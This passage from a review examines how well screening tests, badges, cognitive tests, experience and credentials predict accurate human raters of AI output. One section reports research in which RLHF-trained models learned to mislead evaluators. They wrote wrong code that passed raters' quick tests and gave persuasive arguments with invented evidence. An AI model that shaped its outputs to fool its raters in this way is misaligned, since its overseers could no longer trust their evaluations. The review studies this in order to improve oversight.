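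For a rough estimate, suppose that accuracy varies between workers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, workers in each group label equal numbers of images, and voting has no effect. On the balloon task, the gap between those who passed one test and those who passed the other is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so it could easily be due to chance. On the mounting task, those who passed the mounting test beat the unfiltered group by 11.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a test helps with hard tasks than that a hard test is the best choice for easy ones.

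Morinaga and colleagues also conclude that screening helps more when the production task is difficult. The improvement was larger on the hard task in percentage points, but screening with the mounting test reduced errors relative to the unfiltered group by 59% on the easy task and only 33% on the hard one. A developer who wants to know how many bad labels will remain might care more about those proportions.

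### What the Masters badge predicted

Masters workers did well on the balloon task, scoring slightly higher than people who had passed the test made for it. On the mounting task they scored 52.8%, almost 12 points below unscreened people. That was only 10 points above the score from always choosing the most common label.

Morinaga and colleagues say the badge has no clear criteria, which makes the result hard to explain. If Amazon awards it mainly for a long record of accepted work, and most of that work is simple, the badge may identify workers who are reliable on simple tasks. These workers may also have learned to work fast, which would make them less accurate on images that need a second look. Alternatively, a few prolific members of a group of 26 may have misread the definitions of the four labels. The experiment is too small to distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't establish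 that Masters workers are generally worse at hard tasks. But the result gives developers no reason to use the badge in place of a test, and Morinaga and colleagues cite a separate 2020 study that also found the badge ineffective.

Researchers have continued to rely on the Masters badge. *SimpleToM* required it in addition to its own test. *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* (2024) limited its crowd work to Masters workers in the United States with an approval rate above 90% and at least 50 approved tasks.

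A test score can also be a weak guide to accuracy on difficult work. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) reports on crowd workers who took a qualification test and then looked for faults in computer code. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between their test scores and later accuracy was 0.13. When two workers differed in both score and accuracy, the higher scorer was more accurate about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores still separated good workers from bad ones better than their professions did.

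### Cognitive tests as a general filter

If some of what makes a good worker applies across tasks, a platform could measure it once and use the result for every task. Several researchers have tried this with cognitive tests that psychologists developed for other purposes.

In *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues (2017) gave 24 people in a laboratory four visual tests, such as finding hidden figures, and four language tests, such as unscrambling words. The participants then did eight typical crowdsourcing tasks, including proofreading and judging which of two buildings was taller. Their average test score correlated at 0.89 with their average task performance.

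That figure is of little use in hiring for a single job. When Goncalves and colleagues predicted each person's performance on one task, using a statistical model fitted to the other 23 people, predictions and results correlated at only 0.35 on average. Both figures can be true because, in the simple model with a 30% general component, one test and one different task correlate at 0.30, but the average of eight tests and the average of eight tasks correlate at 0.77, since averaging mostly cancels out specific skills and errors. A platform that offers its workers eight kinds of task could therefore benefit from the higher correlation, but a developer with one rating project would get something closer to the lower one.

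The laboratory results may also have been inflated because none of the participants was a native English speaker, so differences in their English could have affected scores on both the language tests and the language tasks. In a later online experiment with 102 Mechanical Turk workers, average scores on five much shorter tests correlated at 0.47 with average accuracy on five tasks.

Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020), in *CrowdCog*, built a system that used those five tests to assign tasks to workers as they arrived. In the Stroop test, workers named the colour of the letters in a word such as "blue" printed in green. In another, they gave the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five. The others involved switching between questions about a letter and a number, remembering whether a letter matched the one shown three steps earlier, and searching identical squares for a reward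 without clicking the same one twice. A separate statistical model for each task predicted a worker's accuracy from the relevant tests, and workers could receive any task for which the prediction was above 50%.

The study involved 574 workers and four tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, counting infected blood cells, identifying items in paintings, and transcribing old handwriting. Some workers chose their own task with no selection. Others received a recommendation or an assignment based on their cognitive tests. A further group could choose freely but needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95%. (Another group, which tested a method of choosing individual questions, is left out of the table.)

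| Task | No selection | Recommended from tests | Assigned from tests | Approval record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 58.3% | 78.7% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Counting | 57.8% | 69.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Items in paintings | 65.0% | 66.2% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcription | 69.5% | 62.4% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise the improvement from assignment as 5% to 20%, but their detailed results vary more. Assignment raised accuracy by 24.6 percentage points for sentiment, 15.1 for counting, 11.6 for the paintings and 0.8 for transcription. The transcription model used only the test of switching between questions. That test didn't produce the usual drop in speed and accuracy after a switch, so it may not have measured the intended ability in this group.

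The approval record did about as well as the cognitive tests on three tasks and 14 points better on transcription, but the difference across all four tasks was not statistically significant. The cognitive tests would therefore be most useful for newcomers, who have no record yet. Hettiachchi and colleagues calculate that three answers per question from assigned workers were more accurate than nine from unselected workers, at almost the same total cost ($48.31 against $49.14). The cognitive tests made up about two-thirds of the cost of the assigned workers, so the method should become cheaper if a platform can reuse the scores.

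Some of the gain may have come from the workers' persistence. Of the 239 workers who started in the assignment group, 63 received a task. Most of the others left after one session, which contained two of the five tests. Of the workers who completed all five tests, 72% received at least one task. People who complete five tests are probably more patient than average, and patience alone could make them better at counting cells.

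The design also can't show whether matching people to particular tasks was necessary. The researchers would have needed to assign tasks at random to a group of high scorers. If those people had done as well as the matched group, the tests would have been measuring general ability or diligence, and a platform could have used a single ranking for all tasks.

### Telling real faces and voices from artificial ones

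Nobody seems to have repeated the cattle experiment with larger groups, but psychologists returned to the underlying problem in 2025 and 2026. They asked whether people who are good at recognising one kind of thing are also good at noticing when another kind of thing was made by AI.

Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, found that general skill at recognising objects predicted success with AI faces better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI did. In their first study, 250 people saw 75 pairs of faces, most of them for a second and a half, and picked the real one in each pair. They also took tests of recognising faces and of matching or remembering unfamiliar, artificial objects. A second study added intelligence tests.

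This complicates the simple model, because the general part may have several layers. Intelligence helps a little with nearly everything, object recognition helps with many visual tasks, and face recognition helps with faces. Chow and colleagues suggest that the middle layer, object recognition, was the right level for this task. By the same reasoning, a developer choosing a reusable test for raters who compare images might do better with a varied visual test than with an intelligence test or one made up only of portraits.

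This account still includes skill specific to one field. *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability* (2026) describes how researchers isolate that skill. They give people several tasks from the same field and check whether the scores still correlate after removing the effect of general object recognition. Among people with musical experience, scores on different tests of musical notation still correlated after that effect was removed.

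Chow and colleagues used statistical methods that remove measurement error, so their results describe relationships between abilities. A ten-minute screening test would predict less well because its scores include that error. They also used AI faces from an early image generator, because most people would have been guessing with newer ones. In the conference abstract *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier reports that object recognition also predicted accuracy with faces made by ChatGPT-4o, in samples of 68 and 101 people.

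Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. They asked 172 people to judge whether each of 40 faces and 40 voices was real or artificial, and the participants were right about 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices. Skill with faces explained only 2% of the variation in skill with voices, a correlation of about 0.15 that just missed statistical significance.

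The abilities may still be related despite this low correlation. At 54% accuracy on 40 voices, luck alone would produce roughly four-fifths of the variation that Ivory and colleagues observed between people. If luck in the face scores is estimated the same way, the expected correlation would be only about 0.33 even if each person's underlying ability were identical in both tasks. The observed 0.15 is nearly half of that, so the study is compatible with moderate transfer as well as with none. A longer or easier voice test would be needed to distinguish between these possibilities.

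Confidence carried over between tasks far more than skill did. People who felt sure about faces also tended to feel sure about voices, with a correlation of about 0.81, but confidence in a judgement about a voice did not predict whether it was correct. A developer who hired voice raters because they sounded confident in an interview would select people who are generally confident.

Even a small change in material can make a test less predictive. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) cites two earlier studies of people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. These people were better than others at detecting artificial still images, but no better at detecting faked videos. The studies also differed in other ways, so the change from stills to video may not be the only reason for the different results.

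### Vocabulary and relevant search results

Judging whether a web page is relevant to a search is closer to rating AI text, since it involves reading a document and deciding whether it meets someone's need. In *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, Samimi, Ravana and colleagues studied 154 crowd workers who judged pages for eight search topics, with 20 pages per topic. Professional assessors had judged the same pages for a series of search-engine evaluations, and their judgments served as the answer key.

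Each assignment had four pages to judge, followed by a ten-word vocabulary test in which workers chose the closest synonym from four options. The researchers dropped the 81 of 400 assignments with vocabulary scores of three or less. In the rest, workers who scored nine or ten on vocabulary matched the assessors on 76% of pages, compared with 62% for those who scored four to eight. The correlation between vocabulary score and accuracy was 0.32.

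That result is respectable for a test that takes a couple of minutes and contains no relevance judgements, and it may be about as high as the experiment could have shown. Each assignment had only four pages, so chance alone would make accuracy vary almost as much as it did within each vocabulary group, leaving little variation for any test to predict. However, the analysis treated each assignment as a separate case, although many workers completed several, so the result rests on fewer than 319 independent observations.

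The vocabulary test may have measured effort as much as knowledge of the language. Workers took it straight after judging the pages, so anyone rushing through the assignment would tend to do badly on both. A developer who gave the test a few days before the work might find a weaker relationship between the two scores. The timing would matter less if the same people always rush, because the test would then identify consistently careless workers, whom the developer has good reason not to hire.

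Workers' ratings of their own knowledge were much less useful. They rated their knowledge of each topic from 1 to 4, and their accuracy at those levels was 66%, 75%, 71% and 60%, so those who claimed the most knowledge were the least accurate. Their confidence in individual judgements was more informative, with accuracy rising steadily from 47% at the lowest confidence to 73% at the highest. Workers gave their confidence ratings after reading the page, so a developer can't use them to decide whom to admit, but could use them to decide which items need a second opinion.

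Using better raters only modestly improved the final ranking of search engines. Samimi and colleagues combined the judgements within each vocabulary group by majority vote and used the results to rank the engines. For the top ten results of each search, the high scorers' ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.85 with the official ranking, compared with 0.73 for the low scorers. For the top 1,000 results, the figures were 0.90 and 0.86. A project that needs only an overall ranking may gain less from screening than one that trains a model on every individual judgement.

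### When there is no known answer

Whether one cow in a picture is mounting another has a right answer, which anyone can check by looking at the picture again. Choosing the better of two essays is more open-ended, but it depends partly on the same abilities as labelling the picture. A rater who skips half the instructions or reads only the opening paragraph will do badly at both tasks, so a short test on an unrelated task can probably screen out some careless applicants for an open-ended project.

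A narrow screening test is likely to be worse at ranking careful raters than at excluding careless ones. People who read two essays with equal attention can still differ in what they value and how they interpret the instructions, and a test with factual answers doesn't measure either. Suppose these differences reduce the general component from 30% to 10% of the variance in open-ended ratings. The correlation with an unrelated test whose general component is still 30% then falls to √(0.30 × 0.10), or about 0.17, and admitting the top 13% improves the team by 0.28 standard deviations instead of 0.49. The 10% is a guess, and measuring it would require a standard of correctness for the essays.

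Even yes-or-no labels can lack such a standard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 165 crowd workers, three doctoral students and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies, all using the same written rules. Disagreement among the crowd workers and among the models was concentrated on the texts that also divided the students. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less than the models did, and a screening test might have narrowed that gap. But Nakamura and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous texts and rules, which no test of applicants could have fixed. Clearer rules increased agreement among the students.

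The professional assessors' judgments, which served as the answer key in the search study, were an imperfect standard too. Samimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which two such assessors agreed on only 70% to 80% of pages, so the workers with the best vocabulary were about as close to the key as another professional might have been. Workers who claimed extensive knowledge of a topic did poorly, but it is hard to tell why. They may have been overconfident, but Samimi and colleagues also suggest that they may have known the subject and disagreed with the assessors for that reason. A developer who used the same key to screen raters would reject both kinds of people.

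## Whether passing predicts sound ratings of AI-written text

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, followed raters from a screening test to a different rating task, then compared some of the ratings with those of experts. The raters judged short news summaries, most of them written by AI models that are now several generations old. They were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, with more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

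### Two tests and a different final task

In the first test, a qualification task, workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a summary and then explained the instructions in their own words. Next they read three documents, each with one summary, and answered yes or no on whether the summary was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the document, and focused on the most important information. The researchers' own ratings served as the answer key. The last document also came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

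Workers qualified if they passed the attention check and made at most one mistake. Of the 200 who took part, 62 failed the attention check, 112 made at least two mistakes, and 26 qualified. If all 18 answers counted, even a person who is right 90% of the time would have had only about a 45% chance of qualifying.

The second test measured endurance. It had ten parts, each with a document and four AI-written summaries, and workers scored every summary from 1 to 10 for how well it captured the important information. The test had no answer key, and anyone who finished all ten parts passed. Nineteen of the 26 workers accepted it, and 12 finished. It took about an hour and paid $7.50, so it probably selected for willingness to do long tasks for that pay as well as for endurance. One of the 12 submitted most of the parts in less time than a person would normally need to read the documents.

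In each of the final task's 30 parts, workers saw a reference summary and four AI-written ones, with no documents to read. They scored each AI summary from 1 to 5 on how much of its information was in the reference, and again on how much of the reference's information it included. All 12 screened workers accepted the task, and eight finished it within a week. Zhang and colleagues also opened it to workers who met the basic filters but had not taken either test, and 276 of them took part.

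Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.534 among the eight screened workers and 0.080 among the unscreened ones. This is good evidence that a short test can predict how consistently people will do a somewhat different task. But the screened workers also had more practice. Each completed all 30 parts, while the others completed about two on average and had little chance to get used to the scale. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 25 unscreened workers who had finished at least three parts and spent long enough to read the material, agreement hardly changed, so haste probably doesn't explain the gap. Practice might still explain some of it, since three parts are far fewer than 30.

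The workers' agreement may not show that they judged well. Three researchers who specialised in text generation also did the endurance task, and their alpha was 0.201, about half the 0.396 of the 12 workers who passed. The workers may have been much better judges of summaries than the specialists, but it is at least as likely that the specialists had thought about what makes information important and reached different conclusions.

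### The comparison with experts

To check correctness, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 questions from the final task and compared the screened group's median score on each with that of a group of experts. The published rank correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. With an interval this wide, the screened workers may have followed the experts fairly closely or tended to contradict them, so the result doesn't establish whether their ratings were right.

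The published figure may also be mistaken. The paper prints all 50 sets of scores, and the rank correlation calculated directly from them is about 0.33, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.55. The same calculation for GPT-4, which also scored the summaries, gives 0.84, close to the published 0.83. The published interval for the screened workers is about as wide as one would expect from ten questions rather than 50. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. By the recalculated figure, the screened workers' agreement with the experts was modest but better than chance.

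The two groups sometimes disagreed widely on individual items. In one, the reference summary described how rare it is for a chief executive to avoid the press, and the AI summary read, in full, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Raters scored how much of the AI summary's information was in the reference. The experts' median was 1 and the screened workers' was 5. Eight other workers, whom the researchers recruited separately through the company CloudResearch, also had a median of 5. On three of the 50 questions, the screened workers gave full marks and the experts gave 1 or 2. Without those three, the correlation would be 0.52.

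Some gaps between the experts' and the screened workers' ratings may not reflect poor judgement. Two sentences about red panda cubs were identical except that one had "on the Isle of Man" and the other "in the Isle of Man". The experts gave them 5, while the eight screened workers gave them a median of 2. Attentive raters seem unlikely to produce such a low median, so some of the workers may have misunderstood the scale, or the data may contain an error.

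The experts weren't a perfect standard either. They agreed with one another about as much as the screened workers did on the full task (alpha of 0.52 versus 0.534), but the two groups often settled on different answers.

### Screening before the work or filtering after it

A developer can also let everyone work and then drop the least reliable raters. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 276 unscreened workers using a statistical method called MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). MACE treats each rating as either the right answer or a guess, and estimates how often each person guesses by comparing their ratings with everyone else's. The researchers kept people whose estimated competence was above a threshold.

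| Method | Workers kept | Parts with at least one rating | Workers per part | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before the task | 4% of 200 | 30 of 30 | 8 | 0.534 |
| MACE, threshold 0.5 | 19.2% of 276 | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.380 |
| MACE, threshold 0.6 | 15.9% of 276 | 27 of 30 | 1.9 | 0.472 |
| MACE, threshold 0.7 | 7.6% of 276 | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.754 |

The highest threshold produced the best agreement in the table, but it left 12 of the 30 parts with no ratings. Most of the others had ratings from only one worker, which isn't enough to measure agreement. The figure is also partly circular, because MACE keeps workers whose ratings agree and alpha then measures that agreement.

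Zhang and colleagues put the cost at $27 per screened worker and $175 per worker kept by MACE at the lowest threshold. The $27 apparently leaves out recruitment, since eight workers at that rate come to $216, but the two tests alone cost $514. Including the tests, screening cost about $730 in total, compared with $420 for MACE. Screening was still cheaper per complete set of ratings, at about $91 against $175, and a developer who reuses the same workers doesn't have to pay for recruitment again. For a single small job that needs only two or three ratings per item, filtering afterwards with MACE could be the better choice.

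Neither method clearly produced more correct ratings. For the workers MACE kept, the paper reports a correlation of 0.10 with the experts, although the scores it prints give 0.07. That is lower than the 0.33 for the screened workers, but 50 questions are too few to be confident about the difference.

### How raters come to share an error

Screened raters can agree and be wrong because they have the same habits. A simple model divides each rating into three parts:

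rating = quality of the output + shared bias + individual error

Suppose that quality accounts for 20% of the variance in ratings, a shared liking for confident prose for 35%, and individual error for 45%, and that the three are independent. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. The average of eight raters correlates with quality at 0.57, and even an unlimited number of raters would raise this only to 0.60, because averaging does not remove the shared bias.

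If the same raters stopped caring about confidence, the correlation between any two of them would drop sharply to 0.31, but the correlation between quality and the average of eight raters' scores would rise sharply to 0.88. A developer who selected raters for agreement would choose the raters who care about confidence, and so would a statistical filter like MACE.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a bias of this kind in people who would have passed most screening. The raters were native English speakers with perfect approval records on the recruitment platform Prolific. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response written for a different request, and the raters scored it below the genuine one more than 97% of the time. They also agreed well on whether a response contained a factual error (Gwet's AC1 of 0.64).

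The researchers then added hidden instructions that told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of raters marked errors in the resulting responses, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The raters missed many factual errors, and more in authoritative responses than in cautious ones. The cautious responses contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, perhaps because they were shorter, but the raters thought they contained more.

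Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are not a fully independent standard. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and how highly raters scored its quality. Better answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores. The experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone.

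Raters' judgement of one quality can also affect their judgement of another. When raters saw a response to the wrong request, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and then find errors to match. If a screening test asks about several qualities of the same summary, an applicant with the right overall impression might likewise get most of the answers right without checking each quality.

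*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that people evaluating language models relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and that fluent writing and frequent citations could hide factual mistakes. An attention check would not identify these people as poor raters, because they had read the answers.

### When training produces more persuasive errors

A model trained on ratings can learn to suit raters' shared habits without getting better at the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They used two small models from 2023. One answered questions about long passages from *QuALITY* and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

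The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who could program in Python. The raters practised on warm-up examples while the researchers checked their error rates. The raters then judged outputs from before and after the model's training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

After the model was trained, raters approved more of its outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Wen and colleagues measured how often raters accepted a wrong output, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. For programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For answers about passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, which the researchers had trained on preferences from a public website for comparing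 chatbots.

Less effort doesn't explain the raters' higher error rates. They used the full three minutes on passages written before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setup, so the higher averages don't come from a few easily misled raters.

After the model's training, the raters' usual checks stopped working. Many raters judged a program by writing a few simple tests or looking for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, and its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. An earlier wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the rater's first test. The trained model's code was also harder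 to read, so raters relied even more on their own tests. On the passages, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable.

The programming result partly reflects the study's design. The researchers didn't have many human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how raters check code. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less. The danger of models misleading raters is therefore probably greatest for open-ended work, where no program can check the output. The time limits may also have made raters easier to mislead, although many production raters work under time pressure too.

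A screening score therefore measures how accurately a particular person judges a particular model's outputs. If a test contained ten wrong programs that the model wrote before training, the average rater in the experiment would catch about seven of them, but only about five of ten written after training. A developer that admitted raters based on the earlier programs would overestimate how well they catch errors once it had trained the model.

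### Recognising AI-written text

Some people seem able to recognise AI-written text even as models improve, but the early evidence was discouraging. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 crowd workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

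The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. Accuracy was 52% after written advice about what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with answers and explanations, and 53% after three pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and no method reliably helped across stories, news and recipes. Agreement was highest, with an alpha of 0.11, among people who received written advice and judged stories, and their accuracy was 50%.

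Clark and colleagues found that untrained workers gave nearly twice as many reasons about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Once workers had trained on practice texts, half of their reasons were about content and a third were about form. The training changed what workers paid attention to but did not make them much more accurate.

Four years later, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported far better results in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. Five freelancers first read 60 articles each, half by people and half by GPT-4o. The four who rarely used language models or never used them for writing recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did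 about as well. On average, these five experienced raters recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones.

The five then read another 240 articles, including some by other models and some that the researchers had revised to hide signs of AI authorship. The group's majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The raters had received no training and no feedback on their answers.

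The two studies differ in more than the raters' experience. Clark and colleagues' workers read five short extracts, while the freelancers read 60 complete articles per batch and wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict. Newer chatbots may also have a more recognisable style than GPT-3. But the four inexperienced freelancers read the same articles under the same conditions and still did little better than chance, so easier texts and better working conditions can't fully explain the difference in results. The study of freelancers included only nine people, so it is weak evidence of how well screening for experience would work. A developer could easily ask raters about their experience, then test whether the answers predict accuracy.

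Confidence would have been a poor criterion for choosing raters, because the inexperienced freelancers rated theirs at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not much lower than the experienced group's 4.39.

### Tests that go out of date

The group did well overall, but one person did very poorly. The table compares two of the five experienced raters by their accuracy on AI-written and human-written articles combined.

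| Rater | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paraphrased GPT-4o (180 articles) | o1-Pro, with and without instructions to avoid detection (120 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 | 87% | 89% |
| Annotator 3 | 96% | 53% |

On the first three batches, Annotator 3 looked like the better choice. OpenAI then released o1 during the study, and Annotator 3 recognised only 16.7% of the AI articles written by its o1-Pro version. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the figure fell to zero. Russell and colleagues traced the failure to Annotator 3's habit of treating contractions, slang and other informal touches, which o1-Pro used often, as signs of a human author.

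A screening test based on the first 180 articles would have been far longer than most real tests, and it would still have ranked these two people in the wrong order for the next model. The test would still have had some value, since the other three experienced raters stayed accurate. The change of model revealed that one rater depended too heavily on a single clue. The majority verdict was almost unaffected because the five raters relied on different clues.

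Automatic detectors can fail in the same way. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes detectors for mathematical and scientific writing whose performance dropped when GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, recognised at most a quarter of the new models' passages, although an earlier version had matched the five freelancers on news and magazine articles. The researchers retrained their own detectors with 1,150 passages from the new models, about 1.5% of the training data, and detection clearly improved. One detector's rate on proofs by GPT-6 rose from 27% to 65%. People don't learn as software does, but the result suggests that even a few fresh examples can be worth adding to a test.

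Tests that ask applicants to judge quality go out of date as models' errors change. One AI summary in Zhang and colleagues' final task contained the words "a huge amount of us have a smartphone, a smartphone and a gadget". Applicants who spot a sentence like that have shown they are paying attention, but current models rarely write one. Even in 2023, Hosking and colleagues found language errors in fewer than 1% of model outputs. A test that gives equal marks for noticing bad grammar, repetition and unfaithful claims could admit people who do well on the first two but often miss unfaithful claims, which matter most in production.

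The obvious remedy is to draw test items from the model that raters will judge. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) came close to this. Crowd workers had to take a qualification task before they could mark errors in AI-written text. The task's examples came from a set that also supplied seven of the 32 texts in each rater's main batch. Of the 230 people who took the qualification task, 50 went on to the main one.

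Persuasive errors in fresh items can also fool the people who write the answer key. A developer can reduce this risk by using questions with independently established answers, as Wen and colleagues did. Several people working without a time limit had settled the answers to their questions about passages, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. The developer can have the current model write convincing wrong answers to such questions and see which applicants notice the errors. Existing raters would need to take the new test too, since their old scores measure only how well they judged the previous model.

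### Whether good detectors are good judges of quality

Skill at recognising AI-written text has little direct use in most rating work. When a rater compares answers from two models, knowing that both are AI-written doesn't help the rater decide which is better. The skill could even do harm, because someone who has learned to distrust words like "crucial" and "testament" might mark down a correct answer for using them.

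Some of the underlying abilities could still carry over to rating. Vocabulary was the most common clue in the freelancers' explanations (53.1% of them), but some mentioned originality (23.7%), the quality of quotations (22.3%) or clarity (19.5%). Someone who notices that every expert in an article speaks in the same voice may be reading closely enough to notice an invented quotation. But Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, so their results can't show whether the same people would catch false claims.

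Several other studies suggest that recognising AI text and judging it are different tasks. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which readers correctly distinguished AI-written poems from human ones only 46.6% of the time, yet rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged both the origin and the truth of news texts. They correctly identified the origin of true AI-written texts 44.6% of the time, but correctly judged such texts to be true 65.8% of the time. Teaching experience did not guarantee skill at detection either. In a study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts in academic writing.

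These averages show that the tasks differ in difficulty, but not whether the same people do well at both. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) hints that they might, to a small extent. Participants could not reliably tell AI news from human news, but those who reported more familiarity with fake news were somewhat better at identifying the source (a correlation of 0.35) and at judging whether the news was authentic (0.29). Correlations of that size could reflect careful reading or general interest in news. A direct test would have people who are good and bad at detecting AI text check the same AI answers for planted factual errors, and would calculate how well their detection scores predict their error-checking scores.

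Developers who only need to know whether a person or an AI wrote a text have less and less reason to hire human raters. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the best general-purpose language models matched specially trained detectors, and accuracy across 61 models rose closely with overall ability. One of these models could check 1,000 documents for $27, while Russell and colleagues paid their freelancers $2 per article.

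## Where professional credentials and domain tests fall short

Many developers now hire domain experts, who qualify as raters through professional training or experience in the subject. Rating draws on at least four abilities, and most credentials are direct evidence of only one or two. A medical licence may therefore not be enough to show that someone can judge medical answers, even though it is much harder to get than a pass on a ten-item test. For example, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee.

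| Ability | What it means here | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | Knowing that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | Exam questions |
| Solving the task | Writing advice that suits this patient, including what to take instead | Writing an answer for other experts to mark |
| Spotting errors in another's answer | Noticing that a fluent reply suggests a safer painkiller but gives the wrong dose | Finding planted errors |
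| Applying a rating scale consistently | Giving equally flawed replies the same score, today and next week | Rating the same replies twice |

A licensing exam mainly tests knowledge, and years of practice are evidence that someone can solve problems. The four abilities probably go together somewhat, since spotting a wrong dose requires knowing the right one. But even fully trained people can have some of these abilities without the others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline kind of abnormality.

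### Professional translators and crowd workers

The best evidence for hiring professionals comes from translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used news translations from a 2020 competition between machine translation systems that are now long out of date. For each of two language pairs, it compared ten sets of translations, including two or three by humans. Crowd workers scored every sentence from 0 to 6, and so did six professional translators. Another six professionals marked individual errors under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, and a formula converted their marks into error points.

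The table shows five of the ten sources for Chinese to English, with each source's rank in brackets. Fewer error points are better.

| Source | Crowd workers' score | Professionals' score | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human translation B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
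| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

Of the 45 pairs that ten sources make, the crowd workers put 27 in the same order as the professionals who marked errors, only slightly more than the 22 or 23 expected by chance. The professionals who gave scores put 44 in the same order and tied the other one. From English to German, the crowd workers matched on 41 pairs. Their clearest mistake there was to rank a deliberately free human translation fifth, behind two machine systems, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The 2018 paper *Attaining the Unattainable?* cites earlier research in which crowd workers were also more accepting of machine output than professionals were.

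The professionals' ranking has better support. Two separate groups used different methods and reached almost the same order, and one group had to point to specific faults. Automatic quality measures also tended to agree more with the professionals than with the competition's official ratings, which came from crowd workers for Chinese and a mix of researchers and translators for German.

The support isn't fully independent, though, because Freitag and colleagues treat the professionals' error marks as the standard, and two groups of translators could share the same professional preferences. The crowd workers also gave only one rating per sentence, compared with three from the professionals, so some of the inconsistency in their ratings may be noise.

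The professionals agreed much less about individual sentences than about whole systems. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports their pairwise agreement as 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. The harshest of the six Chinese-to-English translators recorded 79% more error points than the most lenient. Averaging over many sentences removes most of this variation from a ranking of systems.

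### Business professionals in GDPval

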